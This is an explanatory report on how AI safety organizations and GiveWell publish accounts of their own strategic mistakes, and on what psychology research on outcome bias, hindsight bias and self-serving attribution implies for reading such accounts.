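# How AI safety organizations explain their own strategic mistakes

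## What these accounts are and who publishes them

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on making advanced AI safe. In December 2020, its *2020 Updates and Strategy* reported that its main research programme had "largely failed". MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, added that he did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the field or a flaw in the theory.

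A self-assessment is an organization's published account of how its decisions turned out and why. Several organizations that work on the risks of AI publish them, some every year. They are useful because outsiders rarely see how a research group or a grantmaker reaches its decisions. They are also difficult to use as evidence, because the people explaining a failure are usually those who made the decisions, or their successors, and they depend on many of their readers for money, recruits or trust. How much they blame bad judgment rather than bad luck can affect that support.

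### The organizations

MIRI is the oldest of the five organizations most relevant to this report. It began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, on the chronology wiki Timelines, its early mission was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It has since changed course more than once. MIRI later described itself as a group of people with a loose set of shared intuitions, who should simply drop an old belief or strategy that turns out to be wrong.

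80,000 Hours gives career advice to people who want their work to do a lot of good. Its *Our mistakes* describes AI safety as "probably the most pressing problem of our time". Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is a grantmaker and one of the largest funders of AI safety work. It directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, and its main funder has been Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The Long-Term Future Fund, which is much smaller, uses donations to make grants for work on AI risk and other long-run dangers, often in modest amounts to individuals.

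Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a company that describes itself as focused on safety, so its explanations also reach customers, investors and regulators. The other four organizations draw many of their donors and readers from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and working time can do the most good.

### GiveWell's list and how the habit spread

AI safety organizations largely took the custom of publishing their mistakes from outside AI. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007. GiveWell asks charities to discuss their record openly, "both the good and the bad", and holds itself to the same rule. In December 2007, Karnofsky argued in GiveWell's *Transparency, measurement, humility* that the organization "can always be wrong", however hard it works, and so should let outsiders into the conversation.

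Karnofsky had posted a question about GiveWell on the community site MetaFilter under another name, then answered it without mentioning that he ran the organization. Timelines' *Timeline of GiveWell* recounts that the board met on 3 January 2008 and that Karnofsky resigned as executive director, though he later got the post back. In June 2008, GiveWell published a review of its first year, giving itself a B+ for research and a C for publicity, the latter mainly because of this episode.

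It is harder to say when GiveWell began its standing list of errors. The current version includes mistakes from as far back as 2006 and marks one entry, about badly drawn grant categories, as "posted 2007". It is doubtful that the list dates from then, because an older version of the same entry mentions a "recent research report" on international aid, and GiveWell did not publish its recommendations on international aid until July 2009. The 2007 date may come from a blog post that December in which Hassenfeld regretted the grant pledges. *Giving is believing*, an early post on the development economics blog Aid Thoughts, describes an area of GiveWell's website called "Our Shortcomings", and its details fit the second half of 2009 or early 2010. The list therefore existed by about then and may be somewhat older. The dates in its headings show when the mistakes happened, which can be years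 before GiveWell admitted them. For example, GiveWell misread a document about a grantee in late 2009 and noticed in August 2011.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, inherited the practice from GiveWell. In 2011 GiveWell set up GiveWell Labs with Good Ventures to look for giving opportunities in any field. Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and a separate organization in 2017. Karnofsky alone signed its annual reviews for 2016 to 2020. He signed the 2021 review with Alexander Berger, a former GiveWell analyst, who has signed the later ones.

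Funding and a shared readership link GiveWell's circle to MIRI. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020, roughly two thirds of the contributions that MIRI listed for that year. Some years earlier, Karnofsky had responded to concerns about the MetaFilter affair on Less Wrong, a forum started by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. Karnofsky, who called himself "a frequent Less Wrong reader", said that GiveWell had disclosed the affair on its "shortcomings list", which visitors could reach from the main navigation bar of its site. MIRI's supporters could therefore see GiveWell's practice of publishing its mistakes, but this does not show that MIRI copied it.

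For 80,000 Hours, the link is again through people and timing. Co-founder William MacAskill published a list of concerns about GiveWell in December 2012, just after the first period covered on 80,000 Hours' own mistakes page (June to November 2012). 80,000 Hours also spent its early years under the Centre for Effective Altruism, together with Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. The Centre and Giving What We Can now keep mistakes pages too.

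Some organizations say where they got the idea for a mistakes page. Sentience Institute, which has surveyed public attitudes to animals and to AI systems, names GiveWell and Animal Charity Evaluators as the inspiration for its page. *Our Mistakes* (2022), from the climate charity evaluator Giving Green, credits several organizations in effective altruism. Once a community expects such a page, having one is probably weaker evidence of an organization's candour than it was in 2009, and readers have to rely more on the entries themselves.

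### Who writes them, and for whom

The head of an organization usually signs its annual review and hopes to keep the confidence of the donors, grant applicants and potential staff who read it. An early GiveWell self-evaluation acknowledged this aim, listing "giving donors ways to evaluate our credibility" among the areas where it had made progress. Open Philanthropy's reviews risked losing readers' confidence by comparing the year's progress with goals it had set earlier, which makes a missed goal hard to excuse. In its review for 2019, 80,000 Hours discussed arguments against funding it. Coefficient Giving is in a different position because its main funder presumably hears bad news before the public does.

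A mistakes page is a public list of errors that an organization keeps on its website. Staff members write it, often without signing, and may draw on older documents. 80,000 Hours, for example, calls its page a selection from its self-evaluations and "not exhaustive". Readers include donors deciding whether to give and critics looking for material. Giving What We Can says *Our mistakes* is meant partly to help outsiders judge whether the organization's corrections are adequate. Scott Alexander, the blogger who keeps Astral Codex Ten's *Mistakes*, offers his list to help anyone assess his credibility.

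The writer thus stands to gain credibility, which has made some readers suspicious. The Aid Thoughts blogger found GiveWell's openness laudable but felt that it was disclosing its mistakes "for the sake of extra publicity". He offered this as an impression, without evidence about motives. The openness also had a real downside for GiveWell, whose entry on the MetaFilter affair was still there in the November 2025 version.

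The person who writes an entry may also have had no part in the mistake. One entry in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Our mistakes* covers 2016 to 2019, when the organization went through five executive directors or CEOs with less board oversight than it now thinks would have helped. Managers who arrive later can admit such problems with little harm to their own reputations.

Strategy updates have no fixed schedule, so an organization's leaders choose when to write one. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief operating officer, wrote the December 2020 update, which quoted Soares and was still MIRI's latest when it described its work in 2021 and 2022. Staff read these updates closely because one may end their projects. Donors read them too, but MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter and said it would make its case once its plans were more solid, so there is less reason to suspect that it shaped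 this update to raise money.

MIRI's wording changed with the audience. Its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020), published nine days after the full update, reported "less concrete progress than we expected" and said that MIRI was scaling the work back. It did not use the word "failed". The newsletter referred readers to the full update, so MIRI was hardly hiding anything, but someone who read only the newsletter would have got a milder picture.

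Admitting a change of course can win respect, but it can also invite hard questions about money. One reader praised MIRI's "impressive epistemic humility" in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. A commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* asked why a rational funder should choose MIRI over other organizations.

A post-mortem examines one decision or incident after the fact. Often the person responsible writes it and colleagues read it first, so mostly personal standing is at stake. Outsiders may get only a summary, as with the post-mortem in which a staff member at 80,000 Hours criticized his own removal of a newsletter sign-up box. *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* describes a more regular practice that GiveWell has begun, comparing past grants with its original expectations, typically two to three years after making them. These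 reviews cover successes as well as disappointments, so they should give a less lopsided sample than documents written because something went wrong. Twelve days after publishing, GiveWell found an error in one of its impact estimates and rechecked both reviews.

A closing report comes at the end of an organization or programme. Its authors no longer have to raise money for the work, so they have one less reason to flatter it. They still have careers and former colleagues to think about, and they naturally want their years of work to have mattered. Former staff and funders read it, as do people considering trying the same thing again.

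### Strategic and operational mistakes

The errors in these documents vary widely in importance. Strategic mistakes concern what to work on, whom to fund or what to promise. Operational mistakes, such as late accounts, broken web forms or a badly run hiring round, occur in carrying out those choices. MIRI's failed programme raises a strategic question. 80,000 Hours' decision to move to the San Francisco Bay Area was also strategic, while its failure to monitor its web forms was operational.

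Operational mistakes are easier to write about because their size and remedy tend to be known. GiveWell lost $4,600 to a cryptocurrency scam in 2022 and responded with extra training for its team and clearer web pages. By contrast, GiveWell believed in late 2021 that it would be raising $1 billion a year by 2025. It calls this "a massive overestimate" and says it led the organization to put too much attention on research staff and too little on fundraising. It gives no figure for the cost, which would be hard to estimate because it depends on donations that never came. The line between operational and strategic mistakes is also not sharp. GiveWell's failure to hire an economist between 2014 and 2016 looks like a staffing matter, but GiveWell thinks it may have recommended fewer top charities as a result.

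An organization may remove strategic mistakes from its published list over time. Around 2015, GiveWell's list of major issues included a business plan that put marketing ahead of research, a 2010 report on equality of opportunity in the United States that took far more effort than it was worth, and months of research in 2011 on unpromising charities. By March 2019 GiveWell had taken all three off that list, and they do not appear on the current page. GiveWell states that it leaves out missteps "where the main cost was to our productivity or growth", which would explain the removals, and it links to the older versions. Still, anyone who read only the current page would underestimate how often GiveWell has changed its mind about strategy.

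### Internal and external explanations

An internal attribution explains a result by the organization's own choices, skill or effort, while an external one explains it by chance, difficulty, other people or outside events. If a traveller misses a flight, "I left too late" is an internal attribution and "an accident closed the motorway" is an external one, and both can be true at once.

Neither shows whether she made an ex ante mistake, which is a decision that was wrong given what the decider knew or could reasonably have found out at the time. If the radio had reported the closure before she set out and she never checked, leaving at the usual hour was an ex ante mistake. If the accident happened after she set out and she had allowed a sensible margin, leaving when she did was not an ex ante mistake, even though an earlier start would have got her to the airport.

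Real explanations often combine the two kinds. In his apology on GiveWell's blog, Karnofsky blamed "a horrible lapse in judgment" and also mentioned that he had been short of sleep and rushing about. GiveWell's mistakes page mentions only poor judgment. People may also accept that a project failed but deny that starting it was a mistake. In a comment on MIRI's 2025 fundraising post, an employee speaking personally wrote that a research push in 2020 and 2021 was "absolutely the right bet" and had produced essentially nothing.

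An organization's rules for which mistakes to list affect which explanations appear there. GiveWell tries to include mistakes that "were preventable", so most of the causes given on its page will be internal, whatever its staff believe about luck in general. Sentience Institute also lists mistakes that looked hard to avoid beforehand and became clear only in hindsight. Counting how often each organization blames itself would therefore measure these rules at least as much as honesty.

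## How to tell a bad decision from a bad result

An organization's explanation of a bad result does not settle whether the decision was bad, so a reader has to examine the decision separately.

Suppose a funder is considering a $50,000 grant to a young researcher. It checks her references, reads her earlier work and reasonably concludes that the project is worth the risk. Funding her is then a good decision, whether the result is good because she makes a useful discovery or bad because she falls ill and has to stop. Now suppose she has abandoned two earlier projects, and the funder skips the checks because she is a friend of someone on the staff. This is a bad decision, even if she makes the discovery instead of abandoning this project too.

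Self-assessments mostly deal with bad results, and it is hard to tell whether a bad result came from a good decision or a bad one. The MIRI employee who called a fruitless research push "absolutely the right bet" was claiming that the decision was good even though the result was bad. Bad decisions that end well rarely reach a mistakes page, because nobody has much reason to look for them. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) points out that people do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well.

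### What one failure shows, and what fifty show

A single failure rarely shows whether the decision was bad or the luck was, because good and bad decision-makers both fail often when the task is hard. Suppose every funder is either sound, with bets that succeed 10% of the time, or poor, with bets that succeed 2% of the time. A donor who knows nothing else about a particular funder starts by assuming a 50% chance that it is sound.

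The funder makes one grant, and it fails. Out of 100 sound funders, 90 would have seen their first grant fail, and out of 100 poor funders, 98 would have. The donor's funder is equally likely to be any of these 188, so the chance that it is sound is 90/188, or about 48%, only slightly below the donor's earlier estimate of 50%.

The same method works for other evidence. Because the donor starts at even odds, the chance that the funder is sound equals the probability of seeing the evidence from a sound funder, divided by the sum of the probabilities of seeing it from a sound funder and from an unsound one.

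| What the donor learns | Probability if sound | Probability if poor | Chance that the funder is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grant failed | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.90 / 1.88 ≈ 48% |
| Ten grants in a row failed | 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349 | 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.817 | 0.349 / 1.166 ≈ 30% |
| One grant, picked out in advance, succeeded | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 / 0.12 ≈ 83% |
| At least one of 50 grants succeeded | 1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.995 | 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.636 | 0.995 / 1.631 ≈ 61% |

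Luck is therefore a fair excuse for one failed long shot. It is a weaker excuse for ten failures in a row, although the donor should still allow a 30% chance that the funder is sound. After 50 straight failures, that chance would be about 1%. Hits-based giving, in which a funder backs many projects that will probably fail, hoping that a few will succeed greatly, roughly fits this pattern. The whole record is therefore much better evidence of whether the funder is sound than any one grant.

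A single success greatly raises the donor's estimate that the funder is sound, because each of a sound funder's grants is five times as likely to succeed as a poor funder's. This holds only if the donor chose the grant before knowing its result. A funder with 50 grants can choose its best one to describe in an annual review, and even a poor funder has a 64% chance of at least one success. Reading about that success therefore raises the donor's estimate only to 61%. If the donor then learned that the other 49 grants had all failed, the estimate would fall to about 7%, because a sound funder would average five successes in 50.

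These figures assume that each grant succeeds or fails independently. If ten grants all depend on one theory and the theory is wrong, they will fail together, and the donor should count them as closer to one failure than ten. A research institute that spends years on a single approach may have made only one or two independent bets, which makes its judgment hard to assess from results alone.

Luck is also a much weaker excuse for failures in routine work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a competent finance team files its accounts on time in 95% of years and a poor team in 60%. One late filing lowers the chance that a team is competent from 50% to about 11% (0.05 / 0.45). How much a failure lowers that chance depends on how often competent people fail at the same task, which is partly why operational mistakes are easier to judge than strategic ones.

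The arithmetic concerns how good a decision-maker's judgment is in general. A funder with good judgment can still make a bad decision about a particular grant, given what it knew at the time, and a reader can identify such a mistake only from the details of the decision.

### Outcome bias

People often count a result for or against a decision even when it shows nothing about what the decider could have known. Psychologists call this outcome bias. Baron and Hershey tested for it by telling people everything relevant that the decider knew, so the result gave them no further evidence about the quality of the decision.

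In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania read 15 short medical cases and rated the thinking behind each decision. The scale ran from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, the average gap was 0.70 points.

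Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have considered the result, and seven answered that they should have ignored it. Those seven still showed the bias, as did four students who believed they had ignored the result.

Medical cases leave room for doubt, because a student might suspect that the physician knew more than the description revealed. A later experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where there was nothing more to know. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated a decision to gamble about 10 points higher when the gamble won, and a refusal to gamble about 5 points lower when the gamble would have won. The second result matters for judging mistakes of omission, where the harm comes from not acting or acting too late. A funder that turns down a long shot, for example, may attract undeserved blame if the project later succeeds with someone else's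 money.

In the last experiment, students preferred the worse decider. The 111 participants, who were taking Baron's course on thinking and decision making, imagined that a classmate was choosing decks of cards for both of them and that a red card would win each of them $20. In one version, the classmate chose a deck with an unknown mix of colours and then switched to an ordinary deck. Among students whose classmate won both times, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose again and 1 became less willing. Among those whose classmate lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. Yet switching made more sense after a loss, because a black card suggests that the unknown deck has fewer red ones.

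*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. The physician's decision averaged 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a larger gap than in 1988. The study used a single scenario, so it adds little about other kinds of decision. Only 44 participants thought that results probably or definitely should not count, an important difference from the Pennsylvania students. Those 44 showed the bias too, but many of the others may have meant something different by a good decision.

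Baron and Hershey did not test people judging their own decisions, as the author of a self-assessment usually does. They suspected that such people might become smug after a success and blame themselves too much after a failure. Self-serving attribution, the tendency to take credit for successes and blame circumstances for failures, would instead lead people to blame themselves too little after a failure.

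### Hindsight bias

Outcome bias can affect even a reader who knows the exact odds the decision-maker faced. Hindsight bias distorts the reader's estimate of those odds, because people who know a result tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the classic experiments in 1975, and a journal on health care safety later reprinted his paper on them as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*.

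Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked them to estimate the probability of four possible endings. One group did not learn how the event had ended. Each of the other groups read that a different one of the four endings had happened. Students who read no ending gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. In all 24 such comparisons, which covered several events, students gave an ending a higher average probability when they had read that it happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points.

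The outcome the students had read about also affected which facts they thought mattered. Those who had read that the British won thought it important that British officers had learned caution after sharp defeats, while those who had read that the Gurkhas won gave this fact much less weight. Someone writing a post-mortem could easily do the same with warning signs, picking out the ones that fit the failure and forgetting how many others had pointed to a different result.

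Trying to set the result aside did not help much. Fischhoff asked other students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending, and they still rated the reported ending 9.2 points higher. When he asked students to guess what uninformed people had answered, they rated it 8.7 points higher. In a related study with Ruth Beyth, people predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union and later tried to recall their predictions. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events that they believed had happened. An organization that describes its original expectations years later is relying on the same kind of memory unless it wrote them down.

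FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the 1975 results and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, which is fairly large for psychology. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference. When they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was only 0.12. The other failure, by Pinto (2024), also looked at depressive symptoms, and its summary is so similar to that of Seda and colleagues that both may report the same data.

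Another recent study is closer to the situation of an organization assessing itself. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* describes a survey by Hartmut Blank and colleagues (2026) of 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences, some of whom had registered their plans before seeing any results. Registration had no relation to how expected the results seemed (a correlation of −0.01), although it ought to make it harder to believe afterwards that one had expected the results all along. Blank and colleagues concluded that psychologists had overestimated how general hindsight bias is. But their survey did not compare anyone's memory with an earlier prediction, so it is weak evidence that researchers are free of the bias. The bias seems to be real, but the 1975 figures are a poor guide to its size in any particular case.

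Hindsight bias may also be hard to separate from real learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes experiments in which people learned facts about things they had earlier guessed at. They became better at estimating new items, but remembered their old guesses as more accurate than they had been. A team that has learned a lot from a failed project may likewise overestimate what it knew at the start and judge itself too harshly. Fischhoff's review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct their earlier point of view might reduce it.

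### When a result is good evidence

A reasonable objection is that outsiders often have little to go on except the result. Baron and Hershey accept this. They distinguish what only the decider knew from what the judge also knows, and they designed their experiments so that the decider knew nothing the judge didn't. Real funders do have private information, such as confidential references, calls with applicants and doubts that staff raised in meetings. When a grant fails, a reader may reasonably become more suspicious that the funder's file contained a warning.

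How much a failure should raise a reader's suspicion depends on how often ignored warnings lead to failure. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a funder ignores a serious warning in 20% of its grants, and that these grants fail 80% of the time while the rest fail 40% of the time. Out of 100 grants, 16 would fail after an ignored warning and 32 would fail without one. A reader who learns only that a grant failed should raise the chance of an ignored warning from 20% to 33%. That may justify asking to see the file, but there is still a 67% chance that the funder ignored no serious warning.

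The objection is strongest when the decider had a lot of private information and has a motive to misdescribe it. Baron and Hershey mention deception as a case where judging by results makes particular sense, even though results are an imperfect guide. The objection loses its force when readers can see the original file, because they then learn nothing more from the result about what the funder knew. It is also weak when the cause of the failure was unrelated to anything the funder could have checked, as with the researcher's sudden illness.

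An organization assessing its own decision can check its records to see what it knew at the time, so it doesn't need to infer this from the result. It can still use the results of a series of similar decisions to estimate how likely each outcome is. But if it publishes only the result and its own verdict, readers have to judge the decision by the result.

### Questions to put to a self-assessment

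A reader can begin by asking what the organization knew when it made the decision. A grant write-up or plan from the time is better evidence than a later recollection. In a staff briefing based on Baron and Hershey's work, the Colorado Division of Probation Services (2019) similarly advises staff in case reviews to consider what was known at the time before they comment on a colleague's decision, and to ask how the colleague reached it.

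Ignorance is also a poor excuse when the organization could have found out the answer in an hour. GiveWell, for example, misread a document about a grantee, and a second reading would probably have caught the mistake. But a research group may have to spend years on a theory to learn whether it works. In that case "we did not know" is a much better defence, although the group could still have asked outside experts first.

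The probability the organization gave at the time also matters. A group that gave its project a 10% chance of success has less to explain after a failure than one that gave it 90%. Calling a project a long shot only after it has failed is much less convincing, because people misremember their predictions. One failure cannot show that a 10% forecast was wrong, but a set of forecasts is easier to check, provided they were recorded. If 50 independent grants each really had a 10% chance of success, all 50 would fail only about once in 200 times.

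A decision is a mistake only if the organization had a better option, such as funding another applicant, waiting or keeping the money. A grant with a 10% chance of success may have been the best one available, and a grant with a 60% chance may have been a mistake if another applicant was clearly better. Readers should look for a specific alternative because, as Baron and Hershey note, one can always argue that a decider should have considered more options or gathered more information. That argument applies equally after a success, but people notice it more after a failure.

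Finally, a reader can tell whether an organization is criticizing its process or only the result by imagining that the project had succeeded. "We committed two years of work before anyone outside the team had checked the central idea" would still be a valid criticism, because it is about the process. "The project produced less than we hoped" would no longer apply, so that complaint alone doesn't show whether the decision was a mistake given what the organization knew at the time.

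## What research shows about self-serving explanations

An organization can try to explain a failure honestly and still go too easy on itself. Psychologists have long studied this bias, called self-serving attribution, in the laboratory. In a typical experiment, people do a puzzle or a test, are told that they did well or badly, and then rate how much the result depended on their ability, effort, the difficulty of the task and luck. People told they did well take more credit for the result than people told they did badly. A difference in skill cannot explain this when the experimenter assigns the feedback at random, as is often the case, because the two groups are then equally skilled on average.

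Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues (2004), in *Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?*, combined 503 independent estimates from 266 studies to measure how much more internal, lasting and general people's explanations of good events were than their explanations of bad ones. Someone who credits passing an exam to being clever but blames failing the next on a noisy room shows this bias on all three counts. The average difference was 0.96 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average explanation of a good event would score higher than about 83% of the explanations of bad events.

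### When the bias grows or shrinks

The self-serving bias appeared in nearly all the samples, but its size varied a lot. It averaged 1.05 standard deviations in samples from the United States, 0.70 in other Western samples and 0.30 in Asian ones. Children and older adults showed the most bias. It was smallest in people with depression, at 0.21, compared with 1.28 in samples without any psychological disorder.

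Research on sport is relevant because it covers teams as well as individuals, and a self-assessment usually explains what a team did. A pooled analysis of 69 studies, with 10,515 athletes, found a self-serving bias of 0.62 standard deviations when athletes explained their own results and 0.63 when they explained their team's. Athletes also claimed more personal responsibility for their team's successes than for its failures, but this gap was smaller (0.28) and the estimate was based on only four results. The analysis found some publication bias, so the true figures may be lower.

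People show a stronger self-serving bias when a result threatens their good opinion of themselves. The meta-analysis *Self-Threat Magnifies the Self-Serving Bias* examined 14 conditions that might affect the bias, including a person's status, mood and freedom to choose the task. For each condition, the bias was larger in the more threatening version. A founder explaining the failure of her life's work should therefore be more prone to the bias than a new manager explaining why a set of accounts was late.

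The bias may also depend on whether anyone can check the explanation. According to *Attributing the causes of group performance*, people see events in a flattering way when the facts leave some room for doubt, but less so when the situation is clear, when observers know enough to contradict them, or when later events could disprove their account. An organization has much more room to flatter itself when it explains why five years of research led nowhere than when it explains why its web form broke.

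Self-serving bias may persist even when the facts are clear. In an experiment in *Immune to Situation*, 22 people read 120 sentences about events between two people, which were meant to be unambiguous, and quickly chose which person was the cause. Participants were less likely to choose themselves than someone else as the cause of a bad event, by 30 percentage points when they were the person acting and by 15 when they were the person acted on. For good events, the gap was 5 points and not statistically significant. The participants avoided blame but did not claim extra credit, although 22 is a small sample.

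### An explanation without vanity

These findings don't prove that people explain failures this way to look good. In 1975 the psychologists Dale Miller and Michael Ross argued that the same pattern could come from ordinary reasoning. People mostly attempt things they expect to succeed at. When they succeed, they credit the abilities they already believed they had, but a failure surprises them, so they look for something unusual that got in the way. Researchers call this the informational explanation, and call the wish to look or feel good the motivational explanation.

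An overconfident person can reason correctly and still reach a self-serving explanation, because they underestimate their own error rate. Suppose a baker makes a serious error with one loaf in 50, and one packet of yeast in 20 is dead. When a loaf fails to rise, the chance that the yeast was to blame is about 71% (0.05 / 0.07), so she will usually be right to blame it, even without any vanity. But if she makes a serious error with one loaf in five and believes it is one in 50, she will still blame the yeast, which is responsible for only about 20% of the failures (0.05 / 0.25).

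One way to separate the two explanations is to study people who expected to fail. *Attributing the causes of group performance* describes a prediction, traced to the psychologist Daryl Bem, that these people should blame themselves for a failure and credit circumstances for a success if they are using ordinary reasoning. If they want to look good, they should still take credit for the success. The small bias among people with depression fits both explanations, because they may expect less of themselves and may also do less to protect their self-image.

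Another way to distinguish a motive from ordinary reasoning is to give an uninvolved observer the same information as the person who did the task, including that person's past results. The two should roughly agree if ordinary reasoning is responsible, so a motive is more likely if the person involved blames circumstances much more than the observer does. Researchers can also raise the personal stakes while leaving people's expectations unchanged, to see whether self-serving explanations increase. The findings on self-threat point towards a motive in this way, but the evidence is weakened because some of the 14 conditions, such as how difficult the task seems, could also change expectations.

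When a self-serving explanation is motivated, the person may be protecting her self-image or trying to impress an audience. Comparing her private and public explanations would help distinguish these motives, because someone who only wants to impress others has no reason to flatter herself in a private note. For an organization, the nearest equivalent is comparing its public account with its internal memos, which outsiders rarely see.

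Dated forecasts are easier to get. If an organization gave a project a 90% chance of success and the project failed, its staff had good reason to look for an unusual cause. If they gave it a 10% chance, failure was the expected result, and they had much less reason to blame an outside event.

### What companies tell their shareholders

Companies' letters to shareholders resemble self-assessments more closely than laboratory tasks do, because each year the head of a company explains its results to people whose money it needs. Researchers identify every statement in these letters that gives a cause for a result, and record whether the result was good or bad and whether the cause was internal or external to the company. "Our new products lifted sales" gives an internal cause for a good result, while "the recession cut our profits" gives an external cause for a bad one. Researchers may also record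 whether the cause was lasting and whether the company could control it. They then check whether external causes appear more often with bad results than with good ones.

James Bettman and Barton Weitz published an early analysis of this kind in 1983 and found the self-serving pattern, but their data did not clearly favour either the motivational or the informational explanation. *Self‐Serving Attributions in Corporate Annual Reports* (Tsang, 2002) repeated the study with 208 annual reports published by companies in Singapore in 1985 and 1994. Tsang found the same general pattern, even though laboratory studies had found a weaker bias in Asian samples. His data fitted the informational explanation better. In profit forecasts, managers are similarly more likely to cite external causes for bad news and internal causes for good news.

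Other researchers have disagreed about why managers give self-serving explanations. Staw, MacKechnie and Puffer (1983), in *The justification of organizational performance*, presented evidence for the motivational explanation. Clapham and Schwenk (1991), in *Self-serving attributions, managerial cognition, and company performance*, agreed that managers repeatedly take credit for good results, but their evidence leaned towards the informational explanation.

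This disagreement is not surprising, because a letter shows only what the company chose to publish, not what its managers believed or said to each other before the lawyers and publicists read the draft. Counting the causes that companies cite also doesn't show whether their explanations are true. Recessions do cut profits, so a company that blames one may be right. The pattern across hundreds of letters suggests that companies explain good and bad years differently, but it cannot show that a particular company is making excuses.

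In a 1984 study, Salancik and Meindl examined chief executives' explanations over 18 years. Managers of companies with unstable performance claimed responsibility for both good and bad results more than managers of stable companies did, and they seemed reluctant to blame events beyond their control. This is harder to fit into a simple self-serving account, since one might expect managers of unstable companies to blame outside events more because they had more to explain away.

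Salancik and Meindl argued that these managers had little control over results and wanted to appear to have more. A chief executive who writes "we expanded too quickly" suggests that a slower expansion would have worked and that she can now expand more slowly. If she writes that the market collapsed, shareholders may worry that it will collapse again. A manager can therefore benefit as much from taking the blame as from avoiding it.

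Self-blame is not a reliable sign of candour. A research group that writes "we managed the project badly" may be admitting an uncomfortable truth, or it may be steering readers away from the worse possibility that even good management would not have solved the problem. Readers need evidence about the project itself to tell which.

### When taking the blame pays

In 2004, Fiona Lee, Christopher Peterson and Larissa Tiedens studied whether taking the blame helps a company. Business Journal's *Companies Benefit by Accepting Blame for Poor Performance* summarizes their main result: companies that took responsibility for poor performance in their annual reports had higher share prices one year later. Lee's explanation, which was close to Salancik and Meindl's, was that claiming responsibility for negative events "makes the organization appear more in control".

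It is unclear how much the admissions themselves contributed to the rise in share prices. Well-run companies may be more willing to admit mistakes and also recover from them faster. Managers may also find it easier to admit a mistake once they know how to fix it, in which case investors could be responding to the fix. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that admitting fault always hurts a company, which is a reason not to treat every admission as a sacrifice.

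Blaming outside events can work too, if readers find the explanation believable. Emory University (2004) described an experiment in which a researcher named Mercer and a colleague showed people a company's bad results and blamed an earthquake. The earthquake struck close to the company's stores in one version and far away in another. People who read the more plausible version, with the nearby earthquake, made gentler predictions about the company's future. The researchers warned managers that implausible self-serving explanations can backfire. An organization that wants to keep its readers' confidence therefore has reason to blame outside events mainly when readers will believe the explanation, whether or not it is true.

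### Apologies for incompetence and for dishonesty

Readers also react differently to failures of competence (skill or knowledge) and failures of integrity (honesty or principle). Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) argued in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* that people draw different conclusions from a single example of each. People know that a skilled accountant can have a bad day, so one error is weak evidence that she lacks skill. But they tend to believe that an honest accountant would never falsify a tax return, so a single falsified return looks like proof of dishonesty.

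Someone who apologizes admits guilt, which reduces trust, and signals that they will do better, which increases it. Kim and colleagues expected the promise to matter more after an error and the admission to matter more after dishonesty. This distinction could explain why earlier experiments seemed to conflict about whether apologizing or denying works better.

They tested the idea on 200 students, most of them graduate business students, who played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a recorded interview in which the recruiter brought up an accusation that the applicant, in her previous job, had filed a tax return that understated a client's capital gains. Some students heard that she had not known the tax rules well enough, and others heard that she had done it on purpose. In some versions the applicant accepted responsibility, apologized and promised that it would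 not happen again. In the others she denied responsibility and blamed office politics.

In general, the apology repaired trust better than the denial when the applicant was accused of incompetence, and the denial worked better when she was accused of dishonesty. The difference appeared in how the students rated her integrity, whether they would hire her and how much responsibility they would give her, but not in their ratings of her competence or in a more general measure of their willingness to take a risk on her.

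A second experiment, with 444 students, added a ruling by the state accountancy board that found the applicant guilty or innocent. The original pattern held on all five measures except perceived competence. Students also trusted the applicant less when the ruling contradicted what she had said. A guilty applicant generally did better if she had apologized, and an innocent one did better if she had denied the accusation.

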